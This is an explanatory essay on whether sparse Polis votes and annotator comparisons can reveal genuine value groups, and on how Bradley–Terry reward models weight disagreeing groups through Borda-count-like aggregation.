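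Predicted votes also distorted groups' apparent opinions. For each statement, Lequeu and colleagues found the group whose approval rate the predictions changed most. Even with the best method, that change averaged about 22 percentage points across statements. An auditor who used predicted votes to describe a group could easily report that it supports a statement most of its members oppose.

A low stability score shows that filling in votes before clustering changes who is grouped with whom, but not which grouping is right. The first clustering also comes from sparse votes, so if its groups were mostly noise, even perfect predictions would score badly because they would replace those groups. The score also doesn't measure how stable Polis's own groups are, because Lequeu and colleagues used a different clustering algorithm and did not test filling in votes with column averages. A useful test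 would be to hide some of the real votes, cluster the rest without any predictions, and score how much the groups change. If that score were also about 20, the predictions would not be the main problem.

The researchers also varied the number of votes per person that the methods could use, from one up to all of them, on three datasets. Accuracy improved with more votes, but community stability stayed between 0 and 18. They conclude that some of the methods' failings are structural, not caused by sparsity. That may be true, but two of the datasets are sparse even with every vote included. In the Remesh consultations on campus protests and the right to assemble, participants cast about 20 to 25 votes each on more than a thousand statements. About 98% of the cells in the vote matrix are therefore empty, and the average number of statements that any two participants both voted on is 0.5. The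 third dataset, a German debate on taxation with 25 statements, has about 62% of its cells filled and is a much better test of the claim.

Grossi objects to imputation for a different reason, which would remain even if the predictions improved. Imputation attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them, which is awkward in a process whose authority comes from asking people what they think.

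### What sparse votes can establish

Halpern and colleagues use a small example to show why overlap matters. An organiser wants to pick two of three statements so that both halves of the voters are represented. Half the voters approve of only the first statement, and the other half approve of both the second and the third. The organiser must therefore include the first. But each statement has 50% support, so if nobody has voted on more than one of the three, the organiser can't tell from the votes which statement that is. Picking two at random succeeds two times in three, and no analysis of those votes can do better, however many people take part.

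Sometimes even votes on pairs of statements are not enough to make a fair selection. In a second example with seven statements, a third of the voters approve of each statement and a ninth approve of any given pair, as if people had decided on each statement independently. Yet one of the seven is essential to a fair selection, and it can be identified only from votes on three statements at a time. PCA chooses its axes from the relationships between pairs, so no direction would stand out here. With 1,002 people voting on 34 of 275 statements, fewer than two people on average will have voted on all three statements in a given set.

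These examples are worst cases, and Halpern and colleagues prove that guaranteeing fair representation even then can require very many participants. If the software must decide in advance which statements to show each participant, the number needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, for a large enough selection. Doubling the number of statements would multiply the number of participants needed by about 2,000. If the software can choose statements based on earlier votes, the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

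They tested this adaptive approach on 13 Polis datasets, using 20 votes per participant and selecting five, seven or ten statements. In 83% of runs, their best version met a standard that guarantees fair representation, and it came fairly close in the rest. They first had to predict the missing votes to get a complete matrix to test against, so the result depends partly on the kind of imputation discussed above. The method finds statements that represent people without assigning anyone to a group, so it may suit an organiser who wants a fair summary better than an auditor who needs to know which people disagree.

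Other researchers have studied how many votes it takes to recover the groups themselves. In *Jointly Clustering Rows and Columns of Binary Matrices*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2013) analyse a simplified table of likes and dislikes in which members of a group share the same true ratings, but some ratings are randomly reversed and most are randomly deleted. They cite an earlier result for the simplest method, grouping each person with the people who gave the most matching ratings. This method recovers every group exactly if the expected overlap between two people exceeds some constant times the logarithm of the number of people. For 1,000 people the logarithm is 6.9, so an overlap of 4.2 would fall short even if the constant were 1.

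Methods that use the whole table can work with less data when groups are large. One such method, assuming an unproven technical conjecture, depends on how many votes a group casts on each statement. With 34 votes per person on 275 statements, a group of 500 people casts about 62 votes per statement and a group of 50 casts about 6. The required number is again a constant times the logarithm, which the large group comfortably exceeds but the small one may not. Xu and colleagues prove that no method can recover groups exactly below a certain bound, but that bound is much lower and does not rule out recovering either group. Still, small groups are the hardest to find, and they are the ones an averaged reward model is most likely to override.

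Florescu and Perkins (2015), in *Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model*, consider a weaker standard than exact recovery, which is sorting better than chance. Applied to votes, their model has two camps of people, two matching camps of statements, and a link wherever someone agrees with a statement. People are more likely to agree with their own camp's statements. If links are too rare, no algorithm can sort the smaller set, here the people, into camps better than chance.

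The campus protest consultation had 309 people and 1,020 statements. Their formula implies that, if people were twice as likely to agree with their own camp's statements as with others, they would need an average of roughly 16 or more agreements each before any algorithm could beat guessing. They cast fewer than 20 votes each, including disagreements. The model ignores the information in disagreements and describes very large tables, so this doesn't prove that groups were undetectable, but it suggests that the data were close to the limit.

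If votes are too sparse to show who belongs to which group, they are probably also too sparse for an auditor to confirm that groups exist. The evidence for this comes from research on networks, where people link to one another and not to statements. *Weak recovery, hypothesis testing, and mutual information in stochastic block models* (2024) proves that in a standard model of sparse networks, both tasks become possible at the same density of links. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) explains that with five or more groups, there is a range of densities in which the links contain enough information to beat chance but no known fast algorithm can extract it.

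### Getting more reliable groups

Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. The Python library Red Dwarf makes this fairly easy. A new analysis uses all the votes at once, so the order in which they arrived no longer matters, and the analyst can leave out the automatic agreements. Polis's database records agreement as −1 and disagreement as +1, while the export does the reverse. Confusing the two would leave the groups unchanged but swap agreement and disagreement in every description of them.

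The analyst can also change the seven-vote minimum, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* describes as a "magic number". A higher minimum makes the placement of the remaining participants more reliable but excludes more people, and no reanalysis can add votes. Because analysts may be tempted to keep adjusting the settings until the groups look sensible, it is safer to fix them before seeing the results.

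Shorter lists of statements do more to reduce the sparsity itself. Across Gelauff's conversations, lists with 10% more statements have only about 2% more votes per participant. If that relationship holds, doubling the list cuts the number of statements two people have both voted on by about a third. But someone has to choose what goes on a short list, and a group whose concerns are missing cannot add them.

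A compromise would be to have everyone vote on the same 20 statements and then on 14 random ones from the other 255. This would raise the average number of statements that two people both vote on from 4.2 to 20.8, without anyone casting more votes. Polis already lets organisers show their own opening statements first, and the median organiser writes 23. People also disagree with those statements more often than with participants' own (29% of votes compared with 17%), which makes them better at separating people. The resulting groups would mostly reflect disputes that the organiser had thought of, so the random statements would still be needed to look for others.

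Resampling can show how fragile the groups are, whatever the design. The analyst hides a random part of the votes, clusters again, repeats this a few hundred times and tabulates how often each pair of people ends up together. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) produces a similar table with a different method, which estimates the probability that each pair of members of the US Congress belongs in the same cluster. Its best estimate has five main clusters, while party labels would give two. An auditor can use such a table to work with the people who reliably stay together and leave the rest unassigned.

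Polis always reports at least two groups, so a second check tests whether the votes support any division at all. The analyst shuffles each statement's votes among the people who voted on it. This preserves each statement's popularity and the pattern of missing votes but destroys any connection between one person's votes. If the shuffled data produce clusters with silhouette scores as good as those from the real data, the analyst has no evidence from the votes that the groups are real. The analyst can also check whether group membership is related to how many votes people cast or the day they arrived, since the map can separate people by either of these alone.

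Clustering errors that survive these checks tend to make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group truly support a statement, and the clustering puts 15% of each group in the other. The measured figures become 71% and 29%, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 42. Sparse votes can also exaggerate differences, because the analyst describes the groups using the same votes that k-means used to separate them. Testing the groups on statements left out of the clustering avoids this.

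Resampling cannot recover votes that people never had the chance to cast. If Polis stopped showing a minority's statement after ten rejections, every resample will be missing the same votes. Organisers can fill this gap by asking a random sample of participants to return and vote on randomly chosen statements, including the neglected ones. This requires a way to contact participants, which Polis's default set-up lacks because it recognises returning participants by a browser cookie.

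## Are opinion groups made up of people with different values?

Even if every participant had voted on every statement, so that missing votes could not put anyone in the wrong group, the opinion groups might still not be value groups. They would accurately summarize how people voted, but k-means might have divided a continuous range of opinion or grouped people who voted alike for different reasons.

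### Dividing a continuum

Imagine that views on pets run along a single line, from a strong preference for dogs to a strong preference for cats, and that people's positions follow a bell curve. Most people are near the middle and there is no gap anywhere. An analyst who runs k-means with two clusters will get the two halves of the curve. On a scale where the standard deviation is 1, the average member of each half is √(2/π), or about 0.80, from the middle. The share of the variance that the two clusters account for is the square of that distance:

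$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

Splitting this population into two groups therefore accounts for 64% of the variance, even though the population has no real groups. The average silhouette coefficient is about 0.55, almost the same as the 0.56 for the two groups in the six-person pet conversation. Yet 31% of people are closer to the dividing line than to the centre of their own group, and two people just on either side of the line agree about almost everything.

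Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, give the general rule for a bell-shaped cloud of points in any number of dimensions. The best division into two accounts for

$$\frac{2}{\pi} \times \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

of the variance, where $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the cloud's longest direction and the sum is the total variance in all directions. In the Uber conversation, the longest direction captured 22% of the variance in the votes. If those opinions had formed a single cloud, cutting it in half would have accounted for about 14% of the variance in the votes but about 50% of the variance on the two-dimensional map, which leaves most of the other differences out. Groups can therefore look much more distinct on the map than they are in the votes.

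### Comparing the data with a population that has no groups

The check suggested earlier for sparse data, shuffling each statement's votes, can't rule out a continuum of opinion, because votes on a continuum are also connected. For example, someone who thinks dogs are more loyal will probably also deny that cats make better company. Real votes from a continuum would therefore cluster much more clearly than shuffled ones, even without separate groups. An auditor also needs to compare the real votes with artificial data that have the same connections but no groups.

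A test called SigClust checks whether data divide into two clusters more tightly than a single cloud of points would. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, explain that it uses the cluster index, which is the sum of squared distances from the points to their own cluster's centre, divided by the sum of squared distances to the overall centre. Lower values mean tighter clusters, and a bell curve split at its middle scores 0.36. The analyst generates perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets from a single bell-shaped cloud whose variance in each direction matches that of the real data, splits each dataset in two with k-means and records the index. If the real index is lower than almost all the artificial ones, a single cloud is an implausible explanation for the data. When Keefe and Marron tested gene activity in 551 kidney tumours, the real index was 11.8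 standard deviations below the artificial average.

Such a result shows only that the data did not come from one bell-shaped cloud. Opinions might be spread evenly from one extreme to the other, with no groups at all. Splitting that range in half would still account for 75% of the variance, so with enough people the test would reject the single cloud. Helgeson and Bair instead compare the data with a distribution that has one peak but need not be bell-shaped. They smooth each variable just enough to leave a single peak, restore the correlations between variables, and cluster samples drawn from the result. An auditor should apply this test to people's positions on the map's axes rather than to their separate votes, because votes on any contested statement pile up at agree and disagree even if the underlying opinions vary smoothly.

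K-means can also miss a group that exists. It minimises the total squared distance to the cluster centres, and splitting a large group often reduces that total more than separating a small one does. Keefe and Marron show this with an elongated cloud of 60 points and two distant points. K-means cuts the cloud in half because that gives a lower index (0.43) than separating the two distant points (0.67). By a rough calculation, a minority of 5% whose views differ from the majority's at right angles to the main dispute would have to be about 3.6 standard deviations away before k-means separated it. An auditor looking for neglected values could therefore find two halves of the majority, with the minority hidden inside one of them.

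Looking for more clusters may not isolate a small group. In the kidney data, three tumours were far from all the rest, but k-means with three clusters divided one of the large groups again. Keefe and Marron address this by giving small clusters more weight in the index. They recommend trying several moderate weights, because the heaviest weight tends to separate one or two outliers regardless of the data's structure.

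### A single peak among 15,000 people

The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of the values people express when they choose between chatbot responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the national population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with stage fright, and chose among four short responses. One was a language model's default answer, two came from opposite ends of a value dimension, and one was balanced between those ends.

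Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first contrasts traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and authority, with secular-rational ones. The second contrasts survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Zhang and colleagues scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0. They left out the default answers and averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

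In every country the scores had a single peak near the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four quadrants, from traditional and survival-oriented to secular and self-expressive. People seem to vary widely along a continuum rather than form separate groups.

Random error makes both halves of that finding less certain. The two dimensions covered 70% of the prompts, so if the researchers divided these equally, each person saw about seven per dimension. Someone choosing at random among the three scored responses would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so even a population with no preferences would have members in every quadrant. The variation is evidence of different values only if it exceeds what random choice would produce. The same error could also hide distinct groups. If half the population truly averaged 0.4 and the other half 0.6,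 their measured scores would form a single peak.

The choice of questions also matters. In the World Values Survey, which asks about God, abortion and national pride, these dimensions separate countries. Using everyday prompts, Zhang and colleagues found large differences within countries but hardly any between them. The same people could therefore fall into different groups depending on whether an organiser asks about abortion or stage fright, even if their values have not changed.

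### Preferences that nobody could express

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer leaned further towards secular-rational or self-expression values than the balanced response did. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of the human sample scored at least that high on both.

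The 41% figure counts people whose average scores fell within or beyond the models' range, which does not mean they got the answers they wanted. The comparison also slightly exaggerates the models' leanings relative to people's, because the judge called a tie only when it could not separate two responses. A model whose answers were all slightly more secular than the balanced one would score close to 1, while a person with equally mild leanings might choose the balanced response and score 0.5. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The general tendency still matters for preference data, because developers collect comparisons by having people choose among responses from models like these.

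When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

They then tested how much this affects training. They had GPT-4o choose which of two responses to a prompt from the PRISM dataset better expressed a given value, and trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the untrained model only about half the time, close to chance. With the deliberately varied responses, they did so in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o applied the same standard in both cases, so the improvement came from the more varied responses.

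The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which gives an auditor more data per person to cluster. But a language model still determined what counted as diverse, so the options may leave out some views.

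Polis has the same problem with statements that nobody submits. Without the statement that rabbits are undervalued, Dev would look like any other cat person. Participants can fill such gaps only if the organiser lets them. Of the 115 conversations whose moderation policy Gelauff could determine, 59 used strict moderation, under which participants see a new statement only after a moderator approves it. Polis doesn't tell participants whether the statements they submitted were approved. So when a value group doesn't appear in the votes, the public may not include that group, or the list may lack statements on which its members would vote differently from everyone else.

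### The case for taking the groups seriously

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse described a belief system as a set of attitudes that constrain one another, so that knowing one of a person's opinions helps to predict the rest. If opinions are linked in this way, a group label based on a few dozen votes should help an auditor predict members' opinions on questions they were never asked. Converse found much weaker constraint among ordinary Americans than among candidates for Congress, which suggests that the labels will be more informative in some populations than in others.

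Americans' opinions on different issues have since become more closely linked. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, analyzed answers to 14 questions about social policy, economics and racial inequality from national election surveys between 1988 and 2024. They used k-means to divide each survey's respondents into two clusters, then measured the average distance between the clusters' positions on a scale from 0 to 1. This distance grew from 0.22 to 0.36, with a sustained rise between 2008 and 2020, and the clusters moved apart on all 14 questions. In 1988, people with generally right-leaning opinions did not necessarily take a more restrictive view of abortion than people with left-leaning ones, but by 2024 they tended to.

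Over time, the clusters also matched the labels people gave themselves more closely. More members of the left-leaning cluster called themselves liberals and Democrats, and more members of the right-leaning one called themselves conservatives and Republicans. K-means did not use those labels, so the match is evidence that it found a division people recognise.

The distance between the two halves would grow in the same way without two separate camps if people's positions formed a single bell curve and their answers to different questions became more closely correlated. Young and colleagues warn that their clusters are not what people usually mean by left-leaning and right-leaning groups, because k-means also assigns everyone who belongs to neither group to a cluster. They count this as an advantage for measuring polarisation, since a large apolitical centre makes a society less polarised and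 ought to affect the result.

An opinion group can be informative even if its boundary is arbitrary. The boundary between tall and short people is arbitrary too, but it still helps predict who will hit their head on a low door. An auditor can use such a division to check whether a reward model favours one end of a range of opinion, but shouldn't describe the two groups as communities with different values.

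### The same vote for different reasons

Suppose someone adds the statement "Cats should stay indoors" to the pet conversation. Chloe agrees because traffic kills cats. Ana agrees because cats kill birds. Dev disagrees because he believes confinement makes cats miserable. Chloe and Ana vote the same way but care about different things. Chloe and Dev both care most about the cat but vote in opposite ways because they disagree about the facts.

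More statements could separate Chloe from Ana. If someone asked whether cats should wear bells to warn birds, Ana would probably agree, and Chloe might not. Grouping Chloe with Dev is harder, because each new statement about keeping cats indoors will separate them further. The distinction matters in practice because good evidence about the welfare of indoor cats might settle Chloe and Dev's disagreement, but not a disagreement over whether birds matter more than a cat's freedom.

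Research on annotators often overlooks this distinction. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators who gave the same labels to texts, assuming that a shared label suggests a shared perspective. They set the number of groups to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any text, preferably an odd number to avoid ties. Each post in Nigerian Pidgin had at least three annotators, so the eleven people who labelled the posts were split into three groups. Across 40 datasets, models trained on grouped labels classified texts better than models trained on majority votes. The groups are therefore useful for prediction, but this result isn't evidence that the eleven annotators held three perspectives.

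Opinion groups may also differ only in degree. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* sorts 348 annotators of English tweets into three clusters, whose members called 22%, 44% and 64% of the tweets sexist. Individual annotators ranged from 10.5% to 93%. The paper treats the clusters as perspectives, but they could equally be three ranges on a single scale from lenient to strict. Two people might have the same idea of what is wrong with sexism and differ only in how certain they need to be before calling a tweet sexist. The clusters were not related to gender, age, ethnicity, education or country, but that doesn't show that their members hold different values.

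Some philosophers and AI researchers think that no record of choices could be enough to show what people value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, and that a single utility scale leaves out values that people cannot trade off against each other. On this view, Ana's vote results from weighing birds against cats, and the vote alone leaves out most of what an AI would need to know to act well in a case she has not voted on.

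### Judgements that change

Some votes may not reflect a settled opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite another of Converse's findings, that on several political issues, people who were asked the same question months apart gave close to random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences, which are opinions formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person rated a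 neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine preference that had not fully settled. These proportions apply only to the 44 cases, which were selected for being inconsistent.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

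Unstable judgements in PluriHarms could create an apparent opinion group, whereas pure noise would mostly blur the groups. Annotators who were more consistent than average rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, so clustering people by their ratings might produce a "permissive" group made up largely of inconsistent people. This is possibly because most of the prompts really are harmful, so erratic answers can only lower a person's average. An auditor who assumed that this group shared a tolerance of risk would check whether a reward model respects that value, even though many of the group's members may not hold it.

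Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the excluded people may have had real but conflicting concerns. Consistency checks also can't detect people who understand the question differently. Asked which response is more helpful, one person may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each could answer consistently, and clustering would separate them, though a clearer question might put them in the same group.

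### Three ways to define a value group

An auditor who wants to report on value groups has to decide what counts as one. At least three criteria are possible, and each fails in a different way.

| Criterion | Evidence needed | Who ends up together by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Similar votes | A vote matrix | People with different reasons, such as Chloe and Ana |
| Shared reasons | Explanations of votes or choices | People who give the same acceptable reason for different private ones |
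| Self-identification | Answers to a question about identity | People who use the same label for different views |

Similar votes are the easiest evidence to collect and the only kind in a standard Polis export. Grouping people by their votes can also identify groups that have no name yet, which demographic categories and party labels can't do.

Shared reasons come closest to what people ordinarily mean by values. Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons, so an auditor could cluster annotators by their choices and then check whether people in the same cluster give similar reasons. Many explanations will be of little use, however. One annotator praised a response for "its measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. That might express a view about childhood or just a preference for cautious answers. Someone would also have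 to interpret thousands of these comments, and people don't always know why they chose as they did.

Self-identification lets people decide whether they belong to a group, and many Americans belong to neither major party. But labels can change while opinions stay the same. Young and colleagues point out that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans will grow if people just get better at working out which party they already agree with. In countries with many parties, or only one, it is unclear which labels to offer. A Polis organiser can ask about identity with meta-statements, but the organiser still chooses which labels to offer.

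The criteria are more convincing together. An auditor could ask a sample of an opinion group's members to explain their votes and say whether a description of the group fits them, then have them vote on reworded versions of some statements a few weeks later. If most give related reasons, recognise themselves in the description and vote the same way again, the auditor has good grounds for calling them a value group. If they vote the same way again but don't meet the other two criteria, the auditor has found a stable opinion group and should report it as one.

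## What does a single reward model do when groups disagree?

Suppose an auditor has found real value groups, and their members also supplied the comparisons used to train a reward model. The model then roughly averages over the groups. Specifically, training averages how often each response wins, which can differ from how much people care about it. A group's weight depends on its size, on which responses people compared, and on who did most of the comparing.

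### A ranking that nobody holds

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and see each pair equally often. From best to worst, 60% of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers consistently.

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 0.7. C averages 0.2. If C's score is set at 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore ranks B over A over C, even though no annotator has that ranking and most like A best.

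| Pair | Annotators choosing the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, because no set of scores could get them all right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B always beats C, then A should always beat C, but 40% of annotators put A last. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that scores can reproduce a set of comparisons exactly only if the odds for every pair are consistent in this way. When they aren't, training finds the closest fit it can.

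In this example, A needs more than a simple majority to come first. If a share *p* of annotators hold the first ranking, A's average win rate is *p* and B's is 1 − *p*/2, so A comes first only when *p* exceeds two-thirds.

### Why scores follow average win rates

A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

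The proof is short. Write $p_{ij}$ for the share of comparisons in which response *i* beats response *j*, $r_i$ for the score of response *i*, and σ for the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to each $r_i$ is zero:

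$$\sum_{j \neq i} \left[\sigma(r_i - r_j) - p_{ij}\right] = 0$$

Each response's predicted wins must therefore add up to its actual wins, so its errors on individual pairs cancel out. In the table, A's predicted win rates of 42% and 78% have the same total as its actual rates of 60% and 60%.

The remaining step is to show that more wins mean a higher score. Define

$$f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$$

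where the sum now includes every response. For response *i*, the extra term is σ(0), or one half, so $f(r_i)$ equals its actual wins plus one half. The function is the same for all responses, and it always rises with *t*. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

The key equation appears in a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result in a small simulation with two equally common types of user. The responses with the highest average value were worth a great deal to one type and nothing to the other. These responses had only middling Borda counts, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda counts.

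Reinforcement learning can turn a small lead in score into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised case, the trained chatbot gives a response with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability before this training and *k* sets how hard the developer optimises. If the chatbot starts out giving A, B and C equally often, *k* = 1 produces B 51% of the time and A 38%. With *k* = 10, B rises to 95% and A falls to 5%. The people are the same in both cases and so is the reward model.

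### What win rates leave out

Many economists and philosophers would compare responses by expected utility, which here means the average value people place on each response. Borda count can rank the responses very differently because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly helps most users but is a serious loss for students who need the grant to afford college.

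Suppose that 80% of users find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, and 20% value it at 10. Including it is then better on average than leaving it out, by 1.2 points. But including it loses 80% of comparisons, so the trained reward model scores it about 1.4 points lower than leaving it out. The users' income is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model.

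Borda count and average value can rank responses differently even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C. Borda count puts B ahead of A, with win rates of 0.65 and 0.6. A's supporters would lose a lot by getting B, but Borda count gives their votes the same weight as votes from people who barely care.

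Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking. The top response gets the same credit whether the person loves it or dislikes it slightly less than the rest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the two measures rank responses identically if people's departures from the average value are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary differences in taste might come close to meeting these conditions, but the conditions fail when one group loves a response that another hates, and everybody finds a second response acceptable. An auditor should therefore expect the measures to differ most on the polarising responses that opinion groups are best for identifying.

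### Why more comparisons don't solve the problem

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer who wants to maximise expected utility sometimes cannot calculate it from people's comparisons, however large the dataset. Suppose everyone values response A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse. If people always choose the response they value more, both populations split evenly between A and B. Their comparisons look the same, so any method that relies on them must give the wrong answer for one population.

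Real people choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices do contain some information about the strength of their preferences. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers an option by 1 point chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 4 points chooses it 98% of the time. If 20% of people prefer A by 4 points and 80% prefer B by 0.6, A has the higher average utility but wins only 48% of the comparisons.

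Asking the same person the same question repeatedly would show how much they waver. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, find that surprisingly few repeats are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right, so halving Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats. But their proof assumes that each repeat is an independent choice, and a person who remembers their last answer will probably repeat it. Developers also rarely have many judgements per person. In one dataset from the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

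In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose recording how long people take to choose. In a standard psychological model of decisions, stronger preferences lead to faster choices. They prove that response times can recover average utility even if each anonymous person makes only one choice, provided everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Their tests used simulated data and an experiment on choices over time, not chatbot comparisons.

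Treating slow votes as a sign of indifference could be a problem for minorities. Gelauff found that Polis participants vote more slowly when they disagree with the majority. If dissenters are slower because they are more careful, a method that makes this assumption will underestimate how much they care.

### What sets a group's weight

The Borda theorem assumes evenly spread comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that without this assumption, training still fits people's choices as closely as possible, but it weights each pair by how often annotators compared it. In the first example, the reward model had to get some pairs wrong. If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, accuracy on that pair matters most, and the scores become 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B. The order changes once the A–B pair is more than twice as common as each of the others, even if everyone's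 preferences stay the same.

Sampling can matter even more when majority preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the best chatbot under RLHF then depends critically on sampling biases. If the majorities in a three-way cycle are the same size, the Borda counts are tied, and any unevenness in the sampling decides the winner.

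The set of responses also affects the weights, because a Borda count scores each response against the others on offer. B leads in the first example only because it always beats C. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. Adding three paraphrases of A also puts A ahead, because annotators are then less likely to see B next to C. This is a realistic problem, since language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a correction from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours. The developer still has to decide which responses count as near.

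Annotators who label more examples also have more influence on the reward model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled training has the same effect on people's welfare, on average, as answering each question by picking one of its annotators at random and copying their choice. Someone who labelled twice as many examples is twice as likely to be picked. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the response, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators judged. In the first example, if each of A's supporters makes 1.5 times as many comparisons as each of B's, A's supporters contribute 69% of the data, and A wins.

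These weights can also vary by topic. A group that supplies 10% of all comparisons but most of those about religion will have much more influence on how the chatbot discusses religion than on anything else. An auditor who knows only the overall make-up of the annotators could miss this.

To see how such weights affect individuals, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, using 15 features of the responses. Under simulated RLHF, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. This also happened when the researchers maximised average welfare directly, so the problem isn't specific to Borda count. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented it but lowered average welfare.

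Before training, some developers label each pair of responses with the majority's choice and discard the votes against it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the first example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the model learns the majority's ranking exactly, as it would if the other 40% had not voted.

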